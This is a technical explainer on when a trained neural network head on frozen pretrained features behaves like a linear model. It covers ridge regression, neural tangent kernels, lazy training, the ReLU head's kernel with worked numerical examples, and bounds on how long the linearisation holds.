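# When a trained deep network behaves like a linear model on frozen features

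## What it means to behave like a linear model on frozen features

A deep neural network passes its input through many layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training means searching for weights that bring the network's outputs close to known answers. Because the outputs depend on products of weights from different layers, with nonlinear steps in between, there is generally no known formula for where the search will end. Statisticians do have exact formulas for linear models, which multiply each input number by one weight and add the results. Under some conditions, a deep network behaves almost exactly like a linear model during training, so researchers can study the linear model instead.

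Practitioners often take a network already trained on a large dataset, remove its output layer, and train a small new part, the head, in its place. The rest of the network is the feature extractor, which turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a vector of features φ(x). The head maps these features to a prediction. If the extractor's weights never change again, the features are frozen. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) uses this setup in its image experiments, passing each image through the frozen network once and then refitting only the head.

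For a concrete case, take 2,000 photographs, each with a numerical rating from a human judge, and the image network ViT-B/16, which has 85.8 million weights without its output layer and produces 768 features per image. The simplest head is a linear head, also known as a linear probe:

f(x) = v · φ(x)

The linear probe has 768 weights, one per feature, in the vector v. Probing a network this way goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used probes as a diagnostic tool and found that the classes became steadily more linearly separable from layer to layer. Linear probing is now a routine test of pretrained networks. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for instance, uses a single linear layer without a constant term on 768 frozen ViT-B/16 features.

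An MLP head (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron) puts a hidden layer between the features and the prediction. With 1,024 hidden neurons it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · φ(x)),  j = 1, …, 1,024

where σ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron has its own 768 input weights wⱼ and one output weight aⱼ, which makes 787,456 weights in all, about 394 for every label. The case for spending so many is that a linear head can only reweight what the extractor already provides. In the experiments of *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing was the cheapest strategy and also the worst, with a validation AUC of 59.5% on a scale where guessing earns 50%. More weights in the head are no guaranteed cure, though: on the frozen language-model features in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a two-layer MLP head never beat the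 linear head by more than 0.012 in macro-F1, a score averaged over classes.

### Ridge regression, gradient descent and kernels

Stack the features of the 2,000 photographs into a matrix Φ with 2,000 rows and 768 columns, and put the ratings in a vector y. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty λ discourages large weights that fit noise in the ratings. There is exactly one solution for any positive λ:

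v = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ Φᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix. A computer solves 768 equations in 768 unknowns, once, and the linear head is finished.

Neural networks have no such formula, so people fit them by gradient descent. It starts from initial weights θ₀ and repeats the step

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

where L is the loss (the measure of error on the labelled examples), ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. For a linear model with squared error the loss surface is a bowl, and small enough steps lead to the bottom. When there are more weights than labels, the bottom is a flat valley: infinitely many weight vectors fit every label perfectly. In that case, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain, gradient descent with tiny steps converges to the solution nearest to the starting weights. Ridge regression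 reaches the same solution if its penalty falls on the distance from the starting weights and λ shrinks towards zero.

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The inner product of frozen features, K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), is one. Ridge regression needs nothing else about the features, because its prediction equals

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where K is the 2,000 × 2,000 table of similarities among the labelled photographs and k(x) lists the similarities between a new photograph and each of them. The two ridge formulas agree because (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹, which one can check by multiplying out, and ΦΦᵀ is the table K. For 768 features the kernel version is a detour. It pays off when the feature map has hundreds of thousands of entries, or infinitely many, since the size of the system depends only on the number of labels. Fitting a function this way is kernel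 ridge regression.

### Three senses of "linear"

Researchers use "linear" for three claims about a set-up like this one. They may mean that the predictor is linear in the features, so that f(x) = v · φ(x) for some v. They may mean that the head is linear in its own parameters, so that the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed functions of φ(x), which can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Or they may mean that the whole pretrained network stays close to a linear model in all of its weights as the extractor is trained too.

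A tiny network is enough to separate linearity in the parameters from linearity in the features. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce it from the deep learning textbook of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Suppose φ(x) has just two entries, z₁ and z₂, each 0 or 1, and the head should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). Fix two hidden neurons,

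h₁ = max(0, z₁ + z₂) and h₂ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1),

and train only the output weights in f = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the pair (h₁, h₂) takes the values (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Ordinary least squares finds w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2, b = 0, and the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, as desired. This head is exactly linear in its trained parameters. No function linear in z₁ and z₂ can do the same, with or without a constant term. Such a function must give the same total on the two diagonals of the square, f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), and XOR requires 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The best a linear head can manage is to answer ½ every time.

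A model can also be linear in the features without being linear in its parameters. Deleting the ReLU from an MLP head gives f(x) = a · Wφ(x), which is linear in φ(x), but doubling both a and W quadruples the output. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such deep linear networks with very wide ordinary networks, whose outputs are linear in the weight updates but usually not in the inputs.

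The XOR head is linear in its parameters because its hidden layer is fixed, and the same holds for any network: when only the last layer trains, Lee and colleagues note, the network and its linearisation are identical. Normally, though, one trains the hidden weights of an MLP head too, and then linearity in the parameters can only be an approximation. The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the head around its starting weights,

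f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

and its features are the 787,456 entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), one per weight, fixed at their starting values. The kernel built from them is the tangent kernel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that any network follows its linearised model for the first few steps of training. They reserve the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes the same regime from inside the network, as one where the hidden representations change negligibly.

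Chizat and colleagues stress that a linearised network is generally not linear in its input, because its gradient features are nonlinear functions of the input. A lazy MLP head can therefore fit patterns like XOR that a linear head cannot, so an MLP head on frozen features need not reduce to a linear probe just because wide networks "become linear". This is easy to get wrong because "frozen features" has two meanings. In *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026), as in much of the theory, the term refers to the gradient entries at initialisation, while people who work with pretrained models use it for the extractor's outputs φ(x).

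For the running example the possibilities look like this:

| What trains | Trained weights | Linear in φ(x)? | Linear in the trained weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 768 | Yes | Exactly |
| MLP head, output weights only | 1,024 | No | Exactly |
| MLP head, all weights | 787,456 | No | Approximately, if training is lazy |
| MLP head and extractor | about 86.6 million | No, and φ changes | Approximately, if the whole network trains lazily |

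The claim in the last row is much stronger than the one above it, and evidence for a lazy head is not evidence for it. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the pretrained weights on a new task, and it often behaved like a kernel method when the task was posed as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same results as a sign that linearisation sometimes fails. It adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, which brings the fine-tuned model and its linearisation closer together. The theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) covers ridge regression on a frozen representation exactly, but its extension to linearised networks is conditional and does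 not prove that training stays near the linear model.

### What the linear model buys, and what it can cost

The first attraction is a closed-form solution. For squared error, Lee and colleagues write the linearised network's predictions on its labelled examples after training time t as

fₜ = (I − e^(−ηΘt)) y + e^(−ηΘt) f₀

where f₀ holds the initial predictions and Θ is the table of tangent-kernel values among the examples. Each eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of ratings across the photographs, and the error along it decays at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. One can read off how far training has got at any moment without running it. A similar formula gives the predictions on new inputs.

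The linear regime also has convergence guarantees. Gradient descent succeeds on an MLP head even though the loss surface is not bowl-shaped. The usual explanation is that, with so many weights, some perfect fit lies close to any starting point, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari judge this to be still essentially a conjecture in general. For the linear regime, they cite proofs that the training error falls at least as fast as e^(−μt/2), where t is training time and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel table. The guarantee weakens if two photographs have nearly the same gradient features, because μ is then close to zero.

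Many readers will care most about predicting test error. A head with 394 weights per label can fit its training labels perfectly, but a perfect fit doesn't show how large its error will be on new photographs. For ridge regression, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give formulas that split this error into bias and variance, using only the covariance of the features, the true coefficients, the noise in the labels, the penalty and the number of examples. The formulas hold under conditions on the features that a real extractor may not meet.

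Lazy training can lower accuracy. Chizat and colleagues forced widened image classifiers into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by multiplying their outputs by ten million. A VGG-11 network classified 61.7% of test images correctly in that regime and 89.7% with ordinary training; a ResNet classified 56.7% and 91.0% correctly. They trained these networks from scratch, so the hidden layers had to learn useful features, but those layers barely change in the lazy regime. A head on good pretrained features has less to learn, so its accuracy may well drop less. Still, a head can perform poorly even when a linear model describes it accurately.

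### The decisions, in order

Someone with 2,000 labels and a frozen extractor has roughly these choices to make:

1. Decide which weights to train. If only output weights train, ridge regression gives the exact answer and there is nothing to approximate.
2. If the hidden weights train too, write down the linearised model. Then estimate whether the head will stay near it from the output scale, the training time and the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient features change as the weights move.
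3. Choose the width, the depth and the parameterisation, the rule that sets initial weights and learning rates as width changes. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the infinitely wide network, which is exactly linear in its parameters, is a useful model of a real one when the ratio of depth to width is small. The running head, with two layers of weights and 1,024 neurons, has a ratio of about 0.002.
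4. Choose the loss, the step size and the stopping time. A head can start out lazy and leave the regime later.
5. Fit a plain linear head to the same features and see whether the MLP head does anything different.
6. Decide whether to unfreeze the extractor, which reopens the question of linearity for 86.6 million weights.
7. Use linear theory to predict test error only for a model that is linear in its parameters, exactly or to a good approximation. For an MLP head, train the real head and its linearised copy side by side and compare their predictions on photographs that neither has trained on.

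## Writing down the linear model that stands in for a trained head

To write down the linearised model of a head, one needs its output f₀ at the starting weights θ₀ and the gradient of that output with respect to every weight. With one hidden layer, both have short formulas. Write z for the feature vector φ(x) after rescaling it to length 1. The similarity between two photographs is then the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, u = z · z′. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write a ReLU head with m neurons as

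f(z) = √(2/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · z),  j = 1, …, m

and draw all starting weights independently from the standard normal distribution. The multiplier √(2/m) keeps the size of the starting output the same at every width. The gradient has one entry per output weight and a block of 768 entries per neuron:

∂f/∂aⱼ = √(2/m) σ(wⱼ · z)
∂f/∂wⱼ = √(2/m) aⱼ 1[wⱼ · z > 0] z

The bracket 1[·] equals 1 when the neuron is on for this photograph and 0 when it is off. With Δaⱼ and Δwⱼ for the changes since the start, and aⱼ and wⱼ for the starting values, the linearised head is

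f_lin(z) = f₀(z) + √(2/m) Σⱼ Δaⱼ σ(wⱼ · z) + √(2/m) Σⱼ aⱼ 1[wⱼ · z > 0] (Δwⱼ · z)

The first sum uses 1,024 features, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari call random features because they are the outputs of an untrained random layer. The second uses 786,432 neural tangent features, which are copies of z switched on or off by the starting weights.

If no neuron switches on or off, the trained head differs from f_lin by exactly √(2/m) Σⱼ Δaⱼ 1[wⱼ · z > 0] (Δwⱼ · z), a sum of products of two weight changes. Neurons that do switch add a second error. Both errors are small if the weights hardly move, and how far the weights move depends on output scale and training time.

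### How the errors shrink

Stack the gradients of the 2,000 labelled photographs into a table J with 2,000 rows and 787,456 columns. Let r be the vector of residuals, meaning predictions minus labels, and take half the sum of squared residuals as the loss. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, moves the weights at the rate −Jᵀr. For the linearised head, the predictions move at J times the rate of the weights, so

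dr/dt = −J Jᵀ r = −K r

where K = JJᵀ is the 2,000 × 2,000 tangent-kernel table, the Θ of the formula quoted earlier from Lee and colleagues. The solution is r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0), which is that formula with the labels moved to the other side.

Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) derive the same equation for the real network in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*. It is exact there too, as long as K is recomputed from the current weights at every moment. The linearised model keeps K at its starting value, so the quality of the approximation depends on how far K drifts during training.

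For a new photograph, let k(z) list its tangent-kernel values with the labelled ones, and let f₀(X) be the starting predictions on the labelled ones. Then

fₜ(z) = f₀(z) + k(z)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀(X))

Lee and colleagues give this solution and a matching one for the weights. After long training the exponential vanishes, leaving f₀ plus an unpenalised kernel regression fitted to the shifted labels y − f₀(X). Penalising the squared distance from the starting weights with strength λ and training to convergence replaces K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt)) with (K + λI)⁻¹. For ordinary gradient descent with step size η, (I − ηK)ᵏ replaces the exponential after k steps.

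### The kernel of a ReLU head

Multiplying the gradients of two photographs and adding up gives

K_m(z, z′) = (2/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · z) σ(wⱼ · z′) + u · (2/m) Σⱼ aⱼ² 1[wⱼ · z > 0] 1[wⱼ · z′ > 0]

The output weights contribute the first term and the hidden weights contribute the second. Each term is an average over random neurons, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as m grows.

The hidden-layer term depends on how often a random neuron is on for both photographs. Picture the plane through z and z′, which lie at an angle arccos u. Within that plane, the direction of a random wⱼ is equally likely to point anywhere on the circle. The neuron is on for z over one half of the circle and on for z′ over another half, rotated by arccos u, and the halves overlap in an arc of length π − arccos u. Dividing by 2π and multiplying by the 2 in front gives

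κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π

The output-layer term averages the product of the two activations over the same arc. The integral comes out as

κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π

and the whole kernel is

K(u) = κ₁(u) + u κ₀(u)

The formula is standard: *First Learn, Then Memorize* uses it for a two-layer network, with the factor √2 placed inside the activation. If the feature vectors do not have length 1, one multiplies K(u) by both lengths. Some values:

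| Cosine u (also the linear head's kernel) | Output-layer part κ₁(u) | Hidden-layer part u κ₀(u) | Whole head K(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 1.936 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 1.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.333 | 0.942 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| −0.5 | 0.109 | −0.167 | −0.058 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can build the linear model that stands in for a very wide ReLU head by computing the cosines between photographs, applying K(u) to each, and solving 2,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns.

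For any u, K(u) − K(−u) = 2u, as the rows for 0.5 and −0.5 in the table illustrate, so the part of the kernel that changes sign with u is just the linear head's kernel. In this limit, the head can therefore fit linear patterns and many even ones (patterns that give z and −z the same value), but no purely cubic one. Bietti and Mairal reach the same result by decomposing the kernel into polynomial patterns on the sphere, and note that a constant term inside the neurons may remove this limitation.

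The relative size of the two parts depends on the head's setup. In the version Chizat and colleagues derive, the hidden-layer part is proportional to the mean square of the initial output weights, so halving those weights cuts that part to a quarter.

The placement of the multiplier √(2/m) also affects training. Many implementations omit it and draw smaller output weights instead. The starting function is the same, but the gradient with respect to the output weights is larger by a factor of √(m/2). With 1,024 neurons, the output-layer part of K grows 512-fold while the hidden-layer part does not change, so if both layers use the same step size, the head trains almost entirely through its output layer. Lee and colleagues show that the two conventions train identically only with suitable step sizes for each layer.

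### Two photographs worked through

Take two photographs whose feature vectors have cosine 0.5, with labels +1 and −1, and suppose that the head's starting output is zero. The kernel table has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it:

K = [ 2, 0.942 ; 0.942, 2 ]

This matrix has two eigenvectors. In one, the two photographs have equal values, and the eigenvalue is 2.942. In the other, they have opposite values, and the eigenvalue is 2 − 0.942 = 1.058. The labels lie entirely along the second eigenvector, so both errors shrink as e^(−1.058t) and fall to 1% of their starting size at about t = 4.4. The matrix for a linear head started at zero has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, so its errors decay at rate 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and reach 1% at about t = 9.2.

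Most of the difference comes from scale, since the MLP head's kernel has a diagonal of 2 and the linear head's has a diagonal of 1, so it doesn't mean the MLP head is twice as good at telling the photographs apart. Halving the MLP head's kernel, which is equivalent to halving the step size, lowers the rate to 0.529, barely above 0.5. The largest eigenvalue limits how large a step gradient descent can take, so a fairer comparison is the ratio of the slow rate to the fast one, which is 0.36 for the MLP head and 0.33 for the linear head.

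After long training, the prediction for a new photograph whose features have cosines u₁ and u₂ with those of the two labelled photographs is (K(u₁) − K(u₂))/1.058. The table below gives the predictions from this formula, and from its counterparts for the other heads, for a photograph with cosines 0.9 and 0.4 and for one whose features point directly opposite to those of the photograph labelled +1.

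| | Linear head | MLP head, output weights only | MLP head, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rate of the error | 0.5 | 0.391 | 1.058 |
| Prediction at cosines 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Prediction at cosines −1 and −0.5 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 0.05 |

The three heads roughly agree near the labelled photographs. At the point on the sphere opposite the +1 photograph, the linear head must return the negative of its value at that photograph, while the fully trained MLP head returns a value close to zero.

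### Training only the output layer

If the hidden weights stay at their random starting values, the linear model has no neural tangent features and its limiting kernel is κ₁. This model is exact, but in the example the error decays at a rate of only 0.391, compared with 0.5 for the linear head on the same scale.

The kernels differ most on near-duplicates. For two photographs with opposite labels whose feature vectors have cosine 0.99, the error decays at rate 0.010 with a linear head, 0.010 with the output layer alone, and 0.064 with the whole head, so almost all of the gain comes from the hidden layer. At small distances δ between feature vectors, the linear kernel's rate shrinks like δ²/2, while the hidden layer contributes about δ/π, because the gradient jumps when a neuron is active for one photograph and inactive for the other.

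Bietti and Mairal express the same fact as a trade-off. The feature map of κ₁ is Lipschitz, meaning that the features change at most in proportion to a change in the input. The whole head's feature map is not Lipschitz, but the whole head can approximate rougher functions. Whether that helps depends on the labels. If an inconsistent judge gave near-duplicates different ratings, the whole head fits the inconsistency sooner.

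At infinite width, the random starting outputs form a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal, with covariance κ₁. This process can serve as a Bayesian prior over the true ratings. Lee and colleagues show that training only the output layer of an infinitely wide head to convergence produces a random draw from the exact posterior, so the spread across random seeds measures the uncertainty under that prior.

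Training all the weights also gives outputs with a Gaussian spread, but this spread doesn't correspond to any such posterior. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the formula for training all the weights and differed noticeably from the formula for training only the last layer.

One can also fix the output weights and train only the hidden ones, as *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) does with output weights of ±1. The kernel is then proportional to u κ₀(u), and the head is still nonlinear in its trained weights.

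### The offset left by the initial output

The worked example assumed that the head's output starts at zero, but with random initialisation it does not. With the multiplier √(2/m), the starting output on a unit-length feature vector has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every width, so adding neurons does not shrink it. If the labels are ±1, the starting output is typically as large as the labels.

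Long training removes the offset only where there are labels. Rearranging the closed form, the final prediction is

f(z) = k(z)ᵀK⁻¹y + [ f₀(z) − k(z)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X) ]

The bracket is the starting function f₀ minus the head's fit to f₀ at the labelled photographs. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves this decomposition for linearised networks and shows that, averaged over random starts, the bracket never lowers the squared test error. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) gives an equivalent description, in which learning the true function from f₀ is as hard as learning the true function minus f₀ from zero.

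In the two-photograph example, the prediction without an offset is 0.84 for the new photograph with cosines 0.9 and 0.4. The covariance κ₁ gives the bracket a standard deviation of about 0.42, so two heads that differ only in their random seed will often disagree by half a label or more. More labelled photographs close to the new one would shrink the bracket.

Zhang and colleagues tested the decomposition on the Boston house price data, with 400 training examples, 106 test examples and a hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. It predicted the ordinary network's final outputs well, and a version of the network whose output started at zero had a much smaller test error. Their starting weights were five times a common choice, which inflates the starting output, so the reduction in error would probably be smaller for a normally initialised head.

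There are two simple ways to remove the offset. The first is to train the difference f(z; θ) − f(z; θ₀) in place of f, as Chizat and colleagues did for their VGG-11 experiments on CIFAR-10. The difference has the same gradient with respect to θ as f, and therefore the same kernel. This method requires a frozen copy of the starting head, but because the features are also frozen, one can compute the copy's output once per labelled photograph and store it.

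The alternative, symmetrised initialisation, draws 512 neurons at random and gives each a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. The twins' outputs cancel, so the head starts at exactly zero. Their input weights have opposite gradients and separate at the first step. The expected kernel is the same as before, but the kernel fluctuates about √2 times as much from seed to seed because only 512 of the neurons are independent.

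Zhang and colleagues show that in a head with several hidden layers, duplicating only the last one removes all earlier layers' contribution to the kernel. Each unit and its copy receive the same inputs, so the gradients that pass back through them cancel. They instead duplicate the whole network, start both copies at the same weights, and train √½ times the difference between their outputs, which keeps every layer's contribution at its original size.

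Removing the starting output makes sense when it is random noise. A head already trained on a related task may start with useful predictions, in which case f₀ is worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues make the same exception for starting functions that come from meta-learning (training across many tasks to find a good starting point).

### What holds at infinite width

So far K has been fixed by construction. We expect a real head to keep it nearly fixed because of a theorem in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). The theorem covers fully connected networks of fixed depth as the widths of their hidden layers go to infinity. The tangent kernel at the start of training then converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU head, that function is K(u). The kernel stays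 equal to this function over any finite training time as long as the total size of the training signal stays bounded, which holds for squared loss because the error only decreases.

Bahri and colleagues give a rough calculation for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. At the start of training, each output weight and each neuron's input changes at a rate proportional to 1/√m, which is 1/32 for 1,024 neurons. The kernel is an average over neurons that each change little, so it also changes little. The output is a sum of m terms, each multiplied by 1/√m and each changing by order 1/√m before that multiplication. The output therefore changes by order 1, which is enough to fit the labels.

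Lee and colleagues proved a version in which all hidden layers grow together. They assume squared loss, λ_min > 0, and a step size below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel table. Under these assumptions, the gap between the network and its linearised model shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, uniformly over training time.

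As stated, neither constancy proof covers the ReLU head, because ReLU has a kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues assume a twice differentiable activation, and Lee and colleagues assume one whose derivative changes gradually. Jacot and colleagues remark that the smoothness does not seem strictly necessary, and Chizat and colleagues cite other convergence proofs for wide networks that handle the kink. Lee and colleagues also found that the linearised predictions closely matched the outputs, individual weights and loss of a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on 256 CIFAR images. The kernel's convergence at initialisation does not require this smoothness, so it holds for ReLU too.

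For a head of ordinary width, computing K_m from the actual starting weights is better than using the limiting formula. With 1,024 neurons, the diagonal entry for one photograph is 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.11 across random seeds. Lee and colleagues found that the kernel of the finite network predicted its training more accurately than the infinite-width kernel. In their measurements, the kernel's drift during training shrank roughly like 1/m, while the random gap between the starting kernel and its limit shrinks only like 1/√m. Computing K_m takes little compute for a one-hidden-layer head. The formula uses the 1,024 activations and on/off states of each photograph, the starting output weights and the table of cosines, so it doesn't require storing 787,456 gradient entries per photograph.

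## Estimating from scale, curvature and training time whether the linearisation holds

The infinite-width theorems guarantee a nearly constant kernel for any sufficiently wide head, but someone training a head with 1,024 neurons on 2,000 labels needs an estimate for that particular head. A rough estimate uses how far the starting output is from the labels, how fast the gradient features change as the weights move, and how long training lasts. Chizat and colleagues showed that this estimate works for any smooth model with adjustable weights, including narrow models and models that aren't neural networks.

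Let h(w) be the list of outputs on the labelled examples when the weights are w, and let y* be the list of labels. The Jacobian Dh is the table of gradients that the previous section called J. Its size ‖Dh‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a weight change, so ‖Dh‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel table. The second derivative D²h describes curvature, and its size ‖D²h‖ is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian can change per unit of weight movement. If D²h is zero everywhere, the model is linear in its weights.

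### Comparing the loss with the Jacobian over one step

Take the squared loss F(w) = ½‖h(w) − y*‖² and one gradient step w₁ = w₀ − η∇F(w₀). For small η the loss falls by about η‖∇F‖², so its relative change is

Δ(F) ≈ η ‖∇F(w₀)‖² / F(w₀)

The weights travel a distance η‖∇F‖, and the Jacobian changes by at most ‖D²h‖ times that distance. Its relative change is therefore

Δ(Dh) ≤ η ‖∇F(w₀)‖ ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖

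Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially while the Jacobian barely changes, Δ(Dh) ≪ Δ(F). The step size cancels, which leaves the condition

‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖ ≪ ‖∇F(w₀)‖ / F(w₀)

For the squared loss, ∇F = Dhᵀ(h − y*). Chizat and colleagues approximate its size by ‖Dh‖ ‖h − y*‖, which turns the right-hand side into 2‖Dh‖/‖h − y*‖. Dropping the 2 and rearranging gives the criterion

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

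To remove an error of size ‖h − y*‖, the weights must move a distance of at least ‖h − y*‖/‖Dh‖. Moving that far can change the Jacobian by ‖D²h‖ times the distance, and κ is this change as a fraction of ‖Dh‖. (This κ is unrelated to the kernel functions κ₀ and κ₁.)

The criterion is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, as Chizat and colleagues note. For example, the two-weight model h(w) = w₁ − 50w₂², starting at (0, 0) with target 1, has ‖h − y*‖ = 1, ‖Dh‖ = 1 and ‖D²h‖ = 100, so κ = 100. But all the curvature is in the w₂ direction, and the gradient with respect to w₂ is zero at the start, so w₂ never moves and training follows the linearised model exactly.

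The approximation of ‖∇F‖ can also make a head look lazier than it is, because it is accurate only if the errors lie along the top eigenvector of the kernel table. In the two-photograph example, the largest eigenvalue was 2.942, but the labels lay along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.058, so the weights must move √(2.942/1.058) ≈ 1.7 times as far as κ implies.

The value of ‖D²h‖ also depends on how one measures a weight change, which is often unstated in informal proofs. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, computed it for two-layer networks with p neurons. The curvature grows like √p if the size of a weight change is the largest change in any one neuron, and shrinks like 1/√p if it is the Euclidean length over all weights. For the 1,024-neuron ReLU head and a single photograph, ignoring neurons that switch on or off, the first measure gives about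 45 and the second about 0.044. Everything below uses the Euclidean length, as gradient descent does.

### Why a large output scale makes training lazy

Suppose we train αh instead of h, for some fixed number α, and divide the loss by α². Multiplying the output by α multiplies the tangent kernel by α², and the division cancels this factor, so the speed of training is the same for every α. Without rescaling the loss, we would have to divide the step size by α² instead.

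Scaling the output multiplies Dh and D²h by α each. In κ the curvature appears once and the Jacobian squared, so one factor of α survives in the denominator:

κ = (1/α) ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

If the network's output is multiplied by ten, the weights need to move only a tenth as far to fit the same labels. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of that distance, so it falls to a hundredth of its original size before the multiplier is applied and a tenth after.

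Increasing α keeps shrinking κ only if the starting output is zero or close to it. Otherwise ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ grows with α and κ stops shrinking. This is another reason to subtract the starting output or use symmetrised initialisation.

Large starting weights have the same effect as a large α. A ReLU head without constant terms is a product of two layers, so doubling all its starting weights quadruples its output, as α = 4 would. Chizat and colleagues trained a narrow head-like network, with 50 hidden neurons, on 1,000 examples labelled by a network of three neurons. As they increased the starting weights, its test loss rose to a plateau that matched the linearised model. The network was too narrow for width to explain this laziness, which came from the scale of the weights.

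Under the usual multiplier √(2/m), widening a head also lowers κ. Li, Luo and Zhou found in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) that, for deep networks with smooth activations, any starting output scale that grows as a positive power of the width is enough for lazy training, and the usual 1/√m scaling is one such case.

### How long the approximation lasts

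The criterion describes the start of training, and a small drift in the kernel can accumulate over a long run. Chizat and colleagues show that, for any smooth loss, if h(w₀) = 0 and training runs for a fixed time T, the weights move a distance of order 1/α and the outputs differ from the linearised outputs by order 1/α. But the constants grow exponentially with T.

For squared loss the exponential goes away. Let r(t) be the vector of errors of the real model and r̄(t) that of the linearised one, both starting at r₀. By the earlier derivation, they obey

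dr/dt = −Kₜ r and dr̄/dt = −K₀ r̄

where Kₜ is the kernel at time t. Subtracting the equations leaves one term that can only pull the two vectors together, which one can drop, and one that comes from the change in the kernel:

d‖r − r̄‖/dt ≤ ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ ‖r‖

The size of r never exceeds ‖r₀‖, because gradient flow does not increase the loss. Let Lip(h) and Lip(Dh) be upper bounds on ‖Dh‖ and ‖D²h‖ in the region the weights visit. The weights then move no faster than Lip(h)‖r₀‖/α, and the kernel changes by at most 2 Lip(h) Lip(Dh) times the distance moved. Integrating from 0 to T gives

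‖r(T) − r̄(T)‖ ≤ (T²/α) Lip(h)² Lip(Dh) ‖r₀‖²

Chizat and colleagues measure training time in gradient descent steps. With step size 1/Lip(h)², covering time T takes N = T Lip(h)² steps, and the gap is at most N²κ‖r₀‖.

The T² is pessimistic, and Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, replaced it with T. Their bound is

‖r(T) − r̄(T)‖ ≤ min(6κ_T √R₀, √(8R₀)), with κ_T = (T/α) Lip(Dh) √R₀

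where R₀ = ½‖r₀‖² is the starting loss. (They write κ for this quantity; the subscript keeps it apart from the criterion.) The ceiling √(8R₀) equals 2‖r₀‖, and two runs whose losses never rise cannot differ by more than that, so the bound is informative only below it. It applies up to time T = α²ρ²/R₀, where ρ is the radius around w₀ within which Lip(Dh) holds.

The proof tightens two steps of the older one. The older proof bounds the distance the weights travel by assuming they move at maximum speed for the whole run, although they slow down as the loss falls. Under gradient flow, the squared speed of the weights, integrated over time, equals the drop in loss divided by α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance is then at most √(TR₀)/α, which grows only like √T. This change alone turns T² into T^(3/2).

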